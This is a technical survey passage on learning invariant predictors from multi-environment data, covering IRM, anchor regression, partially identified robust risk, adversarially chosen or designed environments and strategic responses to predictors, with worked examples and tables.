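*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example of a shift that can mislead one method but not another. The target Y has variance 2, and one of its effects is X = aY + noise of variance v. In the first environment a = 1 and v = 2, and in the second a = 1/2 and v = 3/2. The regression of Y on X has coefficient 2a/(2a² + v), which is 1/2 in both environments, so a method that compares only coefficients can't detect that X is spurious. A method that also compares the variance of the remaining error can, because that variance is 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second.

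To avoid relying on an exact coincidence, Zhang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each value of a and v. The coefficients then differ with probability one, but EILLS, an existing method that compares coefficients, still often selected X when given 500 samples per environment.

A short calculation shows why. The added noise makes the two coefficients differ by about 0.03, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.045 in the estimated difference. The error variances differ by 0.5, which is more than four times the standard error of that difference. Zhang and colleagues' method compares both the coefficients and the error variances, and it did much better. Comparing a second quantity can therefore help more than a larger sample, provided that this quantity is not also nearly equal across environments.

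### More environments or larger shifts

Zhang and colleagues also tested 2, 3, 5 and 10 environments in a simulation with 20 variables, of which four or five were causes of the target. Each environment had 50 to 275 samples. With more environments of the same sample size, the estimated coefficients were more accurate, and the method could recover the exact set of causes from considerably smaller samples. Each altered environment redrew only about 5% of the coefficients in a common baseline, so the coefficients in any two of these environments had a correlation of about 0.9.

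This result is more likely due to the extra data and the weakness of the spurious features than to strongly correlated environments revealing which features are spurious. Ten environments supply five times as much data as two, which improves any regression. The spurious features were also very weak. If a model already used the true causes, adding a direct effect of the target could reduce the squared error by at most about 0.0025, while the method added a penalty of 0.01 for each variable it used. With enough data, the penalty alone would have excluded such features even if nothing had shifted. The simulation shows that the method works with modest samples, but not how many environments it needs to exclude a strong spurious feature.

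Larger shifts should be easier to detect than small ones. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) tested this on a reduced version of Colored MNIST with about 6,000 training images. In one experiment, colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, as in the original dataset. A second experiment raised the 20% to 50%. Both used the original test environment, where the correlation is reversed. The wider gap raised test accuracy from 28.3% to 49.5% for ERM and from 15.2% to 57.4% for IRM. A network trained on grey images reached 64.5%.

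The wider gap also made colour less useful on average. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images in the first experiment but 70% in the second, while a classifier using shape can reach 75% accuracy. ERM ignores which environment an image came from, so this change is enough to explain its improvement. IRM gained twice as much and went from worse than ERM to better, which suggests that the larger shift helped it as well. A cleaner test would keep the average fixed, for example by comparing disagreement rates of 10% and 20% with rates of 0% and 30%. Zheng and Teng also give general bounds to support larger shifts, but their proofs treat a lower bound on the error as an upper bound.

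Very large shifts also make invariance hard to test. If two hospitals have almost no similar patients, there is little basis for comparing how the label depends on the features. In a linear simulation with strong shifts, Patel found that two natural tests of invariance, which should have rejected the true set of parents in 5% of runs, rejected it in 49% and 100%. A third test, which compared only samples with similar inputs, rejected it in 7% of runs, but it detected a descendant added to the parents only 28% of the time, compared with 81% for the test that had the 49% rejection rate.

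## Shifts confined to a few directions

The software package in the previous section moved two features together and left their difference unchanged. Many changes in a hospital also move features together. A new scanner, or a new rule for which patients use it, can alter hundreds of features at once but always in the same proportions. Hospitals may therefore differ along far fewer directions than there are features.

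The seen directions are those along which the training environments differ. For the spurious means, they are the span of all the differences μ_e − μ_f, and the rank of the shifts is the dimension of this span. With enough environments in general position, the rank reaches d_s. If the shifts are confined to fewer directions, the rank stops at some k < d_s, however many environments the learner collects. This limit can reduce the number of environments needed from d_s + 1 to k + 1, or it can make it impossible to exclude the spurious features.

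### Through the origin or past it

Suppose the spurious variances are equal and the means vary generically within a k-dimensional subspace through the origin. The affine hull of k + 1 such means is the whole subspace, which contains the origin, so by the earlier test no informative spurious combination remains. With 1,000 spurious features and k = 10, IRM needs 11 hospitals instead of 1,001. As with the pair of opposite environments, a learner that does not reach the lowest training error may still keep some spurious combinations that have mean zero in every training environment.

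Low-rank shifts also cause problems for methods that rely on variation in every spurious direction. The mean-based method of Wang and colleagues keeps the d_c directions in which the mean of the positive examples varies least across environments. With ten invariant features, 1,000 spurious ones and k = 10, this mean doesn't vary in 1,000 directions. The method would keep an arbitrary ten of them and lose most of the invariant signal. Keeping all 1,000 solves the problem when data is unlimited, because a classifier trained on them gives no weight to features unrelated to the label.

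Suppose there are three spurious features and the mean in environment e is (1, a_e, b_e), where a_e and b_e vary freely. The rank is 2, and three environments in general position reveal both directions in which the mean varies. But the combination p = (1, 0, 0), the common component of the spurious correlation, has mean 1 in every environment, so adding environments never rules it out. With the usual invariant feature and unit variances, IRM is right 92.1% of the time in training and 50% of the time when the correlations reverse, and more environments of the same kind would not change either figure.

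The correlated hospitals in the previous section also shared a component, but their individual deviations covered every direction, so d_s + 1 hospitals were still enough. In this example, the training environments never differ along the first feature, so it passes every test for invariance available in training. Only an environment outside the training data could show that it is not invariant.

The favourable case, in which the plane of possible means passes through the origin, needs a reason, because a k-dimensional plane placed at random in a larger space misses the origin with probability one. Suppose a single policy determines how strongly each hospital links scanners to sick patients, so that μ_e = t_e·v. A hospital with t_e = 0 then has no spurious correlation, and the line of possible means passes through the origin. If all hospitals also share a practice that adds a fixed correlation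 m in another direction, then μ_e = m + t_e·v, and the line misses the origin. In both cases the shifts have rank one and the differences between environments are the same.

### Covariances that differ along one line

Feature matching has the same weakness. Let the spurious covariance in environment e be

Σ_e = I + s_e·v vᵀ,

where v is a fixed vector of length one and the number s_e changes from one environment to the next. The variance along any other unit vector u is 1 + s_e(u·v)², which is the same in every environment exactly when u is perpendicular to v. Two environments with different values of s_e are therefore enough to find v, and further environments reveal nothing more.

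Two environments are enough if the spurious features predict the label only along v. But if v = (1, 0, 0) and the spurious mean is (1, 1, 0) in every environment, matching discards the first feature and keeps the second, whose correlation with the label is just as spurious. Accuracy is again 92.1% in training and 50% after a reversal.

The guarantees described earlier exclude this case by assumption. Chen and colleagues add full-rank noise to the covariances, and the two-environment procedure of Wang and colleagues assumes that all spurious variances change together. If each hospital instead changed the variance only along its own vector v_e, then with fewer than d_s hospitals there would always be some direction perpendicular to all these vectors. Even a method that compares whole covariance matrices would again need at least d_s environments.

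A learner can sometimes compensate for low rank in one quantity by using another. In the example with means, feature matching keeps the combination (1, 0, 0) because its variance is constant as well as its mean, and would exclude it if the variance changed. Both kinds of method fail to exclude a spurious feature only when its mean and its covariances stay fixed.

### Anchor regression

A learner that cannot exclude every spurious feature can still prepare for larger shifts of the kind it has seen. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a method for this in linear regression. An anchor is a variable that nothing else in the model influences and that makes the data heterogeneous, such as the label of the environment. For a predictor with coefficients b, let r = Y − b·X be the error on one example and r̄_e the average error in environment e. Anchor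 regression minimizes

E[(r − r̄_e)²] + γ·E[r̄_e²].

The first term measures how much the errors vary within environments, and the second penalizes nonzero average errors in individual environments. At γ = 1 the sum is the ordinary squared error, so the method reduces to ordinary least squares, which is ERM for regression. As γ grows, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, a standard way to estimate causal effects.

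Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, this sum equals the largest mean squared error that b can have when shifts occur only along the directions seen in training and are at most √γ times as strong as the training shifts.

Their example has one covariate X, a hidden variable H and an anchor A that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but least squares gives a coefficient of 1.67 because H raises both variables. The coefficient at strength γ is (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). The table shows the mean squared error when a fixed shift t replaces A.

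| Shift t | γ = 0 (coefficient 2) | Least squares, γ = 1 (1.67) | γ = 5 (1.29) | γ → ∞ (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error for every shift, but it is the best of the four only when t exceeds about 3.5. Below that, relying partly on the spurious part of the correlation lowers the error. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also construct a case in which the shift acts on H instead of X. The causal coefficient then does worse than the other three at every shift strength, so even a correct causal effect protects only against shifts in certain directions.

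Anchor regression is not designed to exclude all spurious features, and it requires no minimum number of environments. But its guarantee covers only shifts in the directions seen during training, and a new environment may shift in other directions.

### What the training data cannot settle

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out what any method can achieve in that case. Their model is

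X_e = A_e + η, Y_e = β·X_e + ξ.

The vector A_e is the shift in environment e, and β contains the true effects of the covariates on Y. The noise terms η and ξ may be correlated because a hidden variable may affect both, but they are independent of the shift. Both β and the noise distribution are the same in every environment. One training environment is a reference with no shift. In this model, part of a covariate's correlation with Y can be a real effect and the rest can come from the hidden variable, so a covariate need not be wholly invariant or wholly spurious.

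Their Proposition 1 states that the training data determine β only along the seen directions. The proof compares how X and Y vary together in the reference environment and in environment e:

E[X₀Y₀] = Σ_η β + Σ_ηξ,

E[X_eY_e] = (M_e + Σ_η) β + Σ_ηξ.

Here Σ_η is the covariance matrix of η, Σ_ηξ is the covariance of η with ξ, and M_e = E[A_eA_eᵀ] describes the size and direction of the shift. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves M_e β, which contains no information about the part of β perpendicular to the shift.

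If a vector α is perpendicular to all the seen directions, then replacing β with β + α and Σ_ηξ with Σ_ηξ − Σ_η α, and adjusting the variance of ξ to match, gives a model with the same means and covariances in every training environment. Therefore, no method that uses only means and covariances can distinguish a real effect from a hidden common cause in an unseen direction.

For example, suppose there are two covariates, X₁ and X₂, and the training environments shift only X₁. Least squares in the reference environment gives X₁ a coefficient of 2 and X₂ a coefficient of 1. Comparing environments shows that the true effect of X₁ is 1, so half of its coefficient is spurious. The true effect of X₂ could be 1, zero, or −2 with a strong hidden cause concealing it.

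### The worst case, term by term

Because several models fit the training data equally well, Kostin and colleagues judge a predictor by its largest expected squared error over all of them and over all permitted test shifts. They permit shifts whose second moment E[AAᵀ] is at most

γ M_seen + γ′ RRᵀ.

The matrix M_seen covers seen directions, and the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors in unseen ones. A shift in one of these unseen directions can therefore have a size of up to √γ′. They also assume that the length of β is at most some number C. If β_S is the part of β that the data determine, the length of the undetermined part is at most

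C_u = √(C² − |β_S|²).

Theorem 3.1 then gives the worst-case loss of a predictor with coefficients b as

γ′(C_u + |Rᵀb|)² + γ(β_S − b)ᵀ M_seen (β_S − b) + R₀(b).

The last term, R₀(b), is the ordinary loss in the reference environment. The middle term is the loss added by shifts in seen directions, and it is zero if b matches the true effects in those directions. These two terms together give the objective of anchor regression.

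The first term is new. When an unseen direction shifts, Y changes by an unknown amount that depends on the undetermined part of β, while the prediction changes according to b. In the worst case the two changes have opposite signs, so their sizes add. Choosing b well can reduce |Rᵀb| to zero but doesn't affect C_u. The loss of even the best predictor therefore grows linearly with γ′, at a rate of at least C_u². Without a bound on β, the worst-case loss is infinite for any γ′ above zero.

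In the example, assume that the noise in the two covariates is uncorrelated with variance 1 and that the effect of X₂ is at most 2 in size, so C_u = 2. The part of the loss that depends on the weight b₂ of X₂ is

γ′(2 + |b₂|)² + (1 − b₂)².

| Unseen shift (γ′) | Best weight b₂ | This part of the loss at the best weight | The same with b₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
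| 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 17 | 36 |

When γ′ is at least 0.5, the best predictor ignores X₂. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in general, once γ′ exceeds a threshold, the best predictor "abstains", giving no weight to the unseen directions that may shift. Their formula puts the threshold at γ′ = 1 in this example, so it can overstate how strong the unseen shift must be for the best predictor to abstain.

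Least squares and anchor regression both use b₂ = 1 here, whatever the value of γ, because nothing in the training shifts favors a different value. Their loss grows at a rate of 9, versus 4 for the predictor that abstains. When the unseen shifts are very small, anchor regression is nearly optimal, and so is least squares if the seen directions don't shift.

When the covariates are correlated, anchor regression can be worse than least squares in the unseen directions. Suppose the reference coefficients are still 2 and 1, but the noise in X₁ and X₂ has a correlation of 0.5. As γ grows, the weight of X₁ falls from 2 towards its true effect of 1, and the weight of X₂ rises towards 1.5 because X₂ partly acts as a proxy for X₁. The loss grows with γ′ at a rate of up to 12.25. With a negative correlation, the weight of X₂ would fall instead.

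Kostin and colleagues first checked the theory on simulated data with 15 covariates, a reference environment and six shifted ones, which gave six seen directions. When the test shifts stayed within these directions, anchor regression's loss levelled off as the shifts grew, while least squares' loss kept rising. When they added shifts in two unseen directions, both losses rose much more steeply than the new predictor's, which stayed close to the theoretical limit.

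### Predicting gene activity after unseen interventions

Their experiment on real data uses measurements of gene activity in single cells. In some of the cells, the experimenters had suppressed one gene (a "knockdown"). After preprocessing, the dataset has 162,751 cells and 622 genes. Kostin and colleagues selected the 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells and made each the target of a prediction problem, with the three genes most strongly correlated with it as covariates.

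Each training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three covariates had been knocked down. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had a knockdown of one of the other two covariates, and the rest were new cells with the training knockdown. To vary the strength of the shift, the researchers kept only the test cells whose level of the suppressed gene was closest to its average in untreated cells, from the nearest 10% up to the nearest 90%. They averaged every result over the 28 targets and the three possible training knockdowns.

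Anchor regression and DRIG, a related method that also uses changes in covariance, had the lowest error when the test set contained no unseen knockdowns. When it contained any, both did worse than least squares, and the new predictor did better than all three. Its lead grew with the share of unseen knockdowns. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the older robust methods rose considerably.

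The theory predicts this reversal, but the settings also contributed to it. Kostin and colleagues fixed γ at 50 for anchor regression and DRIG, which prepares them for shifts about seven times as strong as those in training. A smaller γ would have brought anchor regression closer to least squares. Their own predictor was set up for strong shifts in every direction, so it gave little weight to the unseen directions. Ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero without using information about environments, might have gained some of the same stability, but the comparison did not include it.

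Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, found a different ranking on another set of gene data. They trained models to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others, using data from untreated cells and up to ten kinds of knockdown, and tested them on 50 knockdowns of genes outside this group. The table shows the largest mean squared error among the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 random selections of training data.

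| Knockdowns in training | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 |

Anchor regression and DRIG beat least squares throughout, although every test knockdown was new. One reason may be that a new intervention can shift the covariates in a direction already seen in training. Suppressing a gene outside the group changes the nine covariates through the cell's regulatory network, possibly in much the same way as a training knockdown did. The ten training knockdowns also targeted each of the nine covariates in turn, so together they may have covered every direction.

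The other reason is that Yang and colleagues tune each method on the test environments, reporting the setting that gave the lowest error there. Since anchor regression with γ = 1 is least squares, the tuned version is unlikely to do worse than least squares in such a comparison. In practice, someone who doesn't know the test shifts has to choose γ without seeing the test error.

Yang and colleagues also show that an assumption about noise can partly replace missing directions. If the noise in Y is independent of the prediction based on its true causes, that prediction's average squared error should be the same for high and low predicted values. They penalize predictors that violate this condition. With no knockdowns in training, the penalty reduced the worst error from 1.113 to 0.741, again with the best setting chosen on the test environments. The method cannot separate real effects from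 spurious ones if all variables are jointly Gaussian, because least-squares errors then satisfy the condition too.

### What a user can still claim

For example, a hospital network's training sites might all have bought scanners from one supplier. If the linear model holds, the network can claim protection against more extreme versions of the differences among those sites, up to a strength it sets through γ. It doesn't need d_s + 1 sites or knowledge of which features are spurious to make this claim.

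For a hospital with another supplier's scanners, the network can only bound the extra loss from the new shift. The bound depends on the size of that shift and on the largest effect that the unseen directions could have on the target, and the training data provide neither. If that effect is at most 2, abstaining limits the extra loss to 4γ′. If it could be as large as 10, the limit is 100γ′. More sites with the same supplier would improve the estimates along the seen directions but would not reduce the uncertainty about either number. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) also derives bounds on the loss in a new environment, using a causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ.

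Abstaining can also increase error. In the example with two covariates, ignoring X₂ adds 1 to the squared error in every environment where X₂ does not shift. Abstaining is therefore a poor choice if shifts in X₂ are rare or small.

With finite data, the network must also decide which measured differences between its sites to treat as zero. A cutoff that is too low counts noise as a seen direction and wrongly suggests protection there. A cutoff that is too high discards real but weak variation, along with some useful predictive information. Kostin and colleagues point out that the estimate becomes reliable with enough data if the rank is known in advance or a clear gap separates the large differences from the small ones.

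A group of hospitals rarely includes one that could serve as an unshifted reference. Kostin and colleagues show that any training environment can serve as the reference, and they recommend the one with the smallest total variance. The seen directions are then those in which the other training environments differ from the reference, and the guarantee covers test environments that are shifted versions of it.

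## Environments chosen by an adversary or by a designer

The worst-case loss in the previous section lets an opponent pick the test shift but takes the training environments as given. In other theorems someone picks the training environments too, and the number a learner needs then depends on who picks them and why. Four kinds of chooser appear in this literature:

- A hider picks the training environments so that a spurious feature looks invariant.
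- A blurred hider has the same aim, but independent random noise alters every choice.
- An attacker picks only the test environment, often after seeing the predictor.
- A designer picks training environments that expose the learner's mistakes.

### Hiding a feature by repetition

An adversary who chooses the environments can defeat a learner however many there are, for example by supplying the same hospital under a hundred names. Banning exact copies doesn't help, because the adversary can vary everything except the spurious feature it wants to hide. A stricter rule could require the spurious means to be in general position. With equal variances and unlimited data, d_s + 1 environments are then enough, whoever picks them. With finite data, the adversary can still defeat the learner by making the differences tiny. If hospitals differ by δ in the direction that matters, the learner needs more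 than σ²/δ² patients from each, and the adversary can choose δ after finding out how many patients there are. To prevent this, the rule must set a minimum difference in every spurious direction.

An adversary can't hide the spurious features by copying a hospital if random noise perturbs each copy. In the smoothed setting of Chen and colleagues, every copy receives fresh noise in all directions, so the covariances reveal the spurious features even if the adversary makes all the means equal.

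Repetition also has a disadvantage for the hider, because it makes the learner's task easy while it lasts. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that watches a person perform tasks and tries to infer their general preferences. These are numbers θ(s) between −1 and 1, one for each state s the person can be in. Each task adds its own known reward, while θ stays the same across tasks, much like an invariant feature.

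If the learner picks the tasks, it can find each θ(s) by binary search. In every state the person can stay or move to a reference state worth zero, and the choice shows whether θ(s) plus the task's reward is positive. The learner adjusts the rewards for all states at once, so seven demonstrations determine every θ(s) to within 0.01, however many states there are.

If an adversary picks the tasks, it can repeat one task forever, so θ remains unknown, but the learner can then copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake. Amin and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of tasks, a learner that sees a demonstration after each mistake makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown preferences and ε is the smallest loss that counts as a mistake. This kind of protection requires continuing feedback, so a hospital that installs a finished predictor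 and never checks it isn't protected.

### Infinitely many environments can fail too

A learner can also fail when no environment repeats. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce Colored MNIST to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape X₁ differs from Y 10% of the time in every environment, and the colour X₂ differs from Y a fraction β_e of the time in environment e.

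They examine IRM with a linear classifier, the version that researchers use in practice. With squared error, a score φ satisfies its constraint if no rescaling of φ would reduce the error in any environment, which means E_e[φ²] = E_e[φY]. Consider the score φ = uX₁ + vX₂, and write m₁ = 0.8 for the average of X₁Y and m_e = 1 − 2β_e for the average of X₂Y. The constraint becomes

u² + v² + 2uv·m₁m_e = u·m₁ + v·m_e.

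Both sides are linear in m_e, so a score that satisfies the equation in two different environments satisfies it in all of them. One solution is u = 0.8 and v = 0, the invariant predictor. Another is u = 1/(2m₁) = 0.625 and v = √(1/2 − 1/(4m₁²)) = 0.331, which uses colour. This second solution exists whenever shape agrees with the label more than 85.4% of the time. It doesn't exist in the original Colored MNIST, where shape agrees only 75% of the time.

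IRM picks the admissible score with the lowest training error, which uses colour if the average of β_e is below about 0.29. Adding environments helps only if they raise that average. The Gaussian model would have required two or three environments for a single spurious feature.

Kamath and colleagues trained on environments with β_e = 0.2 and 0.25 and tested with β_e = 0.9. The test loss (half the mean squared error) was 0.38 for linear IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. However, all three predictors have the same sign as X₁, so their accuracy stays at 90% and only their confidence is wrong. When they trained neural networks on the corresponding images, IRM did about as well as ERM.

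The failure comes from restricting the classifier to be linear. Full IRM allows any function as the classifier, so it requires the average label at each value of φ to be the same in all environments. The score that uses colour takes four values, and the average label at each of them changes with β_e, so two environments are enough for full IRM to rule it out.

### From a small set of environments to a larger one

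Kamath and colleagues also ask when a predictor that is invariant in the training environments stays invariant in a larger family of environments, indexed by a parameter θ. If we assume only that the distribution changes continuously with θ, no general guarantee is possible. They construct a family in which a learner trained on every environment with θ between 0 and 1/4 still accepts predictors that stop being invariant at larger values of θ.

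Almost any two environments are enough for full IRM if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. The behaviour of an analytic function on any small interval determines it everywhere, so the family can't follow one pattern for some values of θ and an unrelated one for others.

The proof resembles the general-position argument. A representation of finitely many inputs sorts them into groups, and there are finitely many ways to do this. For each grouping, the average labels either agree in all environments or differ between almost any two. The exceptional pairs for each grouping have zero volume, so the exceptional pairs for all groupings together also have zero volume. This last step fails for linear IRM, which has infinitely many scores to consider, so the theorem there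 instead requires a set of training environments with positive volume. Because the result holds for almost any two environments rather than all pairs, an adversary could still pick an exceptional pair.

Finding every invariant predictor may still not be enough, because the learner has to choose among them. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two features X₁ and X₂ take the values −1, 0 and 1. The predictors 0.3·X₁ and 0.3·X₂ are both invariant, but no invariant predictor uses both features. Environments differ in the spread of X₂ and in how the two features together predict the label. If X₂ varies widely in training, IRM selects 0.3·X₂. In a new environment where X₂ is nearly always zero, this predictor gives almost no information about the label, while 0.3·X₁ would have worked as well as before.

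### An attacker against a non-linear representation

With a linear representation and enough training environments, the learned score excludes the spurious features, so an attacker who chooses the test environment cannot affect it. Rosenfeld and colleagues show in Theorem 6.1 of their paper on the Gaussian model that this protection can disappear when the representation is non-linear.

They construct a predictor that behaves differently in different regions. Let the spurious variances equal 1, pick a number ε > 1, and draw a ball of radius √(ε·d_s) around μ_e and another around −μ_e for every training environment. If an example's spurious features fall inside a ball, the representation passes on only the invariant features. Otherwise it passes on all the features, and the classifier gives them the same weights as ERM. The theorem makes four statements about this predictor:

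1. It equals the optimal invariant predictor on all but a share p of the training data, where p is at most exp(−d_s·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).
2. The penalty that IRM uses in practice to enforce its constraint is nearly zero. It is of order p² times the sum of d_s and the average squared length of the means.
3. If the test mean is at least (√ε + δ)·√d_s away from every μ_e and −μ_e, the predictor equals ERM on all but a share q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(√π·δ) of the test data.
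4. If the test mean is also a large enough negative combination of the training means, the predictor is wrong more than 97.5% − q of the time. This part assumes that ERM's spurious weights suit every training environment reasonably well.

For example, let d_s = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, and let the spurious means of three training hospitals have independent standard normal coordinates. The balls have radius 38.7. The spurious features of a typical training patient are 31.6 away from the nearest centre, and at most one patient in 37 trillion falls outside the balls. With the usual invariant feature, the predictor is right 84.1% of the time in training, the same as the invariant predictor.

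Patients at a new hospital drawn from the same distribution are typically 54.8 away from every centre, so the predictor uses ERM's weights for practically all of them. On average over such hospitals, it is right about 52% of the time. Drawing the training means at random therefore gives no protection here, even without an attacker. An attacker who sets the new mean to the negative of the sum of the three training means makes the predictor wrong for almost every patient.

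The usual test, which reverses the correlation in one training hospital, would not detect this failure. The reversal moves the hospital's mean from μ_e to −μ_e, which is also the centre of a ball, so the predictor would still be right 84.1% of the time.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM needs training environments that roughly cover the space of possible environments, in which case ERM would do well too. If the means in the example varied much less from hospital to hospital, the same balls would cover most new hospitals. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and has a nearly perfect training score, but not that a neural network would find it.

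### Inside and beyond mixtures of the training environments

A learner can adapt when it faces an adversary repeatedly. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, study a game with T rounds. In each round, a player picks a predictor, an adversary picks a test distribution, and the player then sees the loss that every predictor would have had on that distribution. The player's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the player's average loss approaches that of the best single predictor.

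Suppose first that the adversary can only mix a fixed set of environments, using nonnegative weights that sum to one. If the losses are strongly convex (they curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola), ERM on all previous rounds has regret of at most order log T. No method can improve on that order, even if it knows all the environments in advance. The lower bound depends on how strongly the environments pull the predictor in different directions, not on how many there are.

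The adversary can go beyond mixtures by using negative weights, as low as −α, as long as all the weights still add to one. In Colored MNIST, mixtures of the two training environments cover colour disagreement rates from 10% to 20%, while the test environment's rate of 90% requires weights of −7 and 8.

If the adversary can see the player's choice in each round, no method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T. The proof uses one parameter b and two losses, which for α = 1 are b² and b⁴ + b²/2. Weighting them by 2 and −1 gives 1.5b² − b⁴. The adversary plays this combination when |b| < 1 and b² otherwise, so the player's loss is at least 0 in rounds where |b| < 1 and at least 1 in the rest. If |b| ≥ 1 in at least half the rounds, the player's total loss is at least T/2, while always playing b = 0 would have given a loss of 0. Otherwise, always playing b = 2 would have given a loss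 of −10 in more than half the rounds and 4 in the others. In both cases, the regret is at least T/2.

The negative loss makes this argument less realistic as a model of hospitals. The average squared error in a real test environment is never negative, so the adversary in the proof can do things that an attacker with real data can't.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider a weaker adversary, who must fix the whole sequence in advance. Keeping regret below order T is possible in principle but NP-hard, because a fast algorithm for it could be used to approximate the largest set of unconnected points in any network. Even with unlimited computing power, regret is at least of order √T, and a version of ERM with added noise achieves this rate. Going beyond mixtures is therefore much harder computationally but only moderately harder statistically. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and log T is about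 9.

These results do not contradict the failures of ERM in earlier sections, because they concern the total loss over many rounds with feedback, whereas the reversed test measures performance in one new environment without feedback. In this game, ERM still keeps spurious features for as long as they reduce the total loss.

### People who respond to the predictor

In some cases, someone chooses the test environment. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, model a leader who publishes a prediction rule and a follower who then changes some of the inputs. In their example, the leader is an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour, and the follower is a driver who wants a lower premium. Adding safety features lowers both the prediction and the real risk, while choosing another colour lowers only the prediction.

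Credit scoring in the United States is a real case. Scoring models traditionally counted accounts on which the applicant was only an authorised user. Companies began charging applicants to be added to strangers' well-kept accounts, which improved the applicants' credit records but not their ability to repay. FICO, a large developer of credit scores, announced in 2007 that it would drop these accounts from its next model. It later gave the accounts less weight instead, after warnings that dropping them might break rules about accounts that spouses share.

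The leader wants a small prediction error after the follower responds. The follower maximizes some other quantity, which the leader may not know. Kühne and colleagues assume that the leader knows which inputs the follower can change and that the follower can't change the target Y directly. The direct causes of Y then form an invariant set, as in Patel's causal graphs, because the follower can't change how Y depends on them.

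The stable blanket is often a better set of features to predict from. It contains the direct causes and direct effects of Y, except the effects that the follower can change and anything downstream of those. It also contains the other direct causes of the effects it keeps. Kühne and colleagues prove that predicting from the stable blanket gives the lowest error in every environment among predictors that ignore the changeable effects and everything downstream of them.

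The follower's response depends on the predictor, so this result alone does not determine which predictor is better for the leader. The stable blanket is at least as good as the direct causes if the follower wants to maximize the leader's error, or to raise or lower the average prediction, with any penalty for the change subtracted from the follower's objective. For other goals, the order can reverse. In one example, the follower wants the average squared prediction to be small. The leader's error is then 0.25 with the stable blanket and 0.22 with the direct causes, because the stable blanket leads the follower to choose a less predictable environment.

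The stable blanket has the lowest worst-case error of all predictors if the follower can make strong enough changes. Being able to replace every changeable effect of Y with pure noise is enough, provided that no other direct effect of Y lies downstream of a changeable one. If that condition fails, ignoring the unsafe inputs can be too cautious. Suppose Y is a coin toss and the follower controls a switch. One input copies Y exactly when the switch is off and with 10% errors when it is on. The stable blanket is empty here, so the leader predicts 1/2 and has a mean squared error of 0.25. Using both the input and the switch keeps the error at or below 0.09 whatever the follower does, because the follower can weaken the input's link to Y but not remove it.

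A third example shows how a follower can break an apparent invariance. Let X₁ = δ_e + Y + noise and X₂ = δ_e + noise, where Y and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The training environments shift both inputs by the same δ_e, so the difference X₁ − X₂ does not depend on δ_e and passes every test for invariance in training, however many values of δ_e the learner sees. Predicting Y as (X₁ − X₂)/3 gives a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 1 for ignoring both inputs. If the follower replaces X₁ with independent noise, δ_e no longer cancels, and the error rises to 1 + (2 + δ_e²)/9, or 2.2 for δ_e = 3.

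Kühne and colleagues tested these ideas on a laboratory device that measures light along a tunnel, with a simulated follower that could choose among 49 settings. A predictor that used all the sensors did worst when the follower had many settings available. A method that tested sets of inputs for invariance in three training environments selected a set that the follower could not exploit. Its error was lowest, or tied for lowest, once the follower could choose among at least a tenth of the settings. This method has no general guarantee, because a set that is invariant in training may not remain invariant after the follower responds.

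### What a designer can do

A designer can succeed with very few environments, as in the earlier example of two opposite hospitals. A designer can also repair an existing collection by adding one environment. In the Gaussian model with equal variances, if the new environment's spurious mean is minus the average of the others, the affine hull of all the spurious means contains the origin. IRM's best solution then excludes the spurious features, for any d_s.

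Research on causal graphs gives a direct comparison between designed and random environments. An experimenter can find out which of two variables affects the other by randomizing one and leaving the other alone. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012) proves that testing every pair among N variables this way can require log₂ N experiments, rounded up, which is ten for 1,000 variables. The experimenter gives each variable a different ten-digit binary number and, in experiment k, randomizes the variables whose k-th digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomizes one variable and leaves the other alone.

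If coin tosses decide which variables to randomize, each experiment has a 50% chance of separating a given pair. With 1,000 variables there are 499,500 pairs, and by the union bound, 24 experiments are enough for at least a 95% chance of separating them all. Independent, dense random choices are therefore nearly as good as a perfect design, whereas an adversary can keep two variables together in every experiment.

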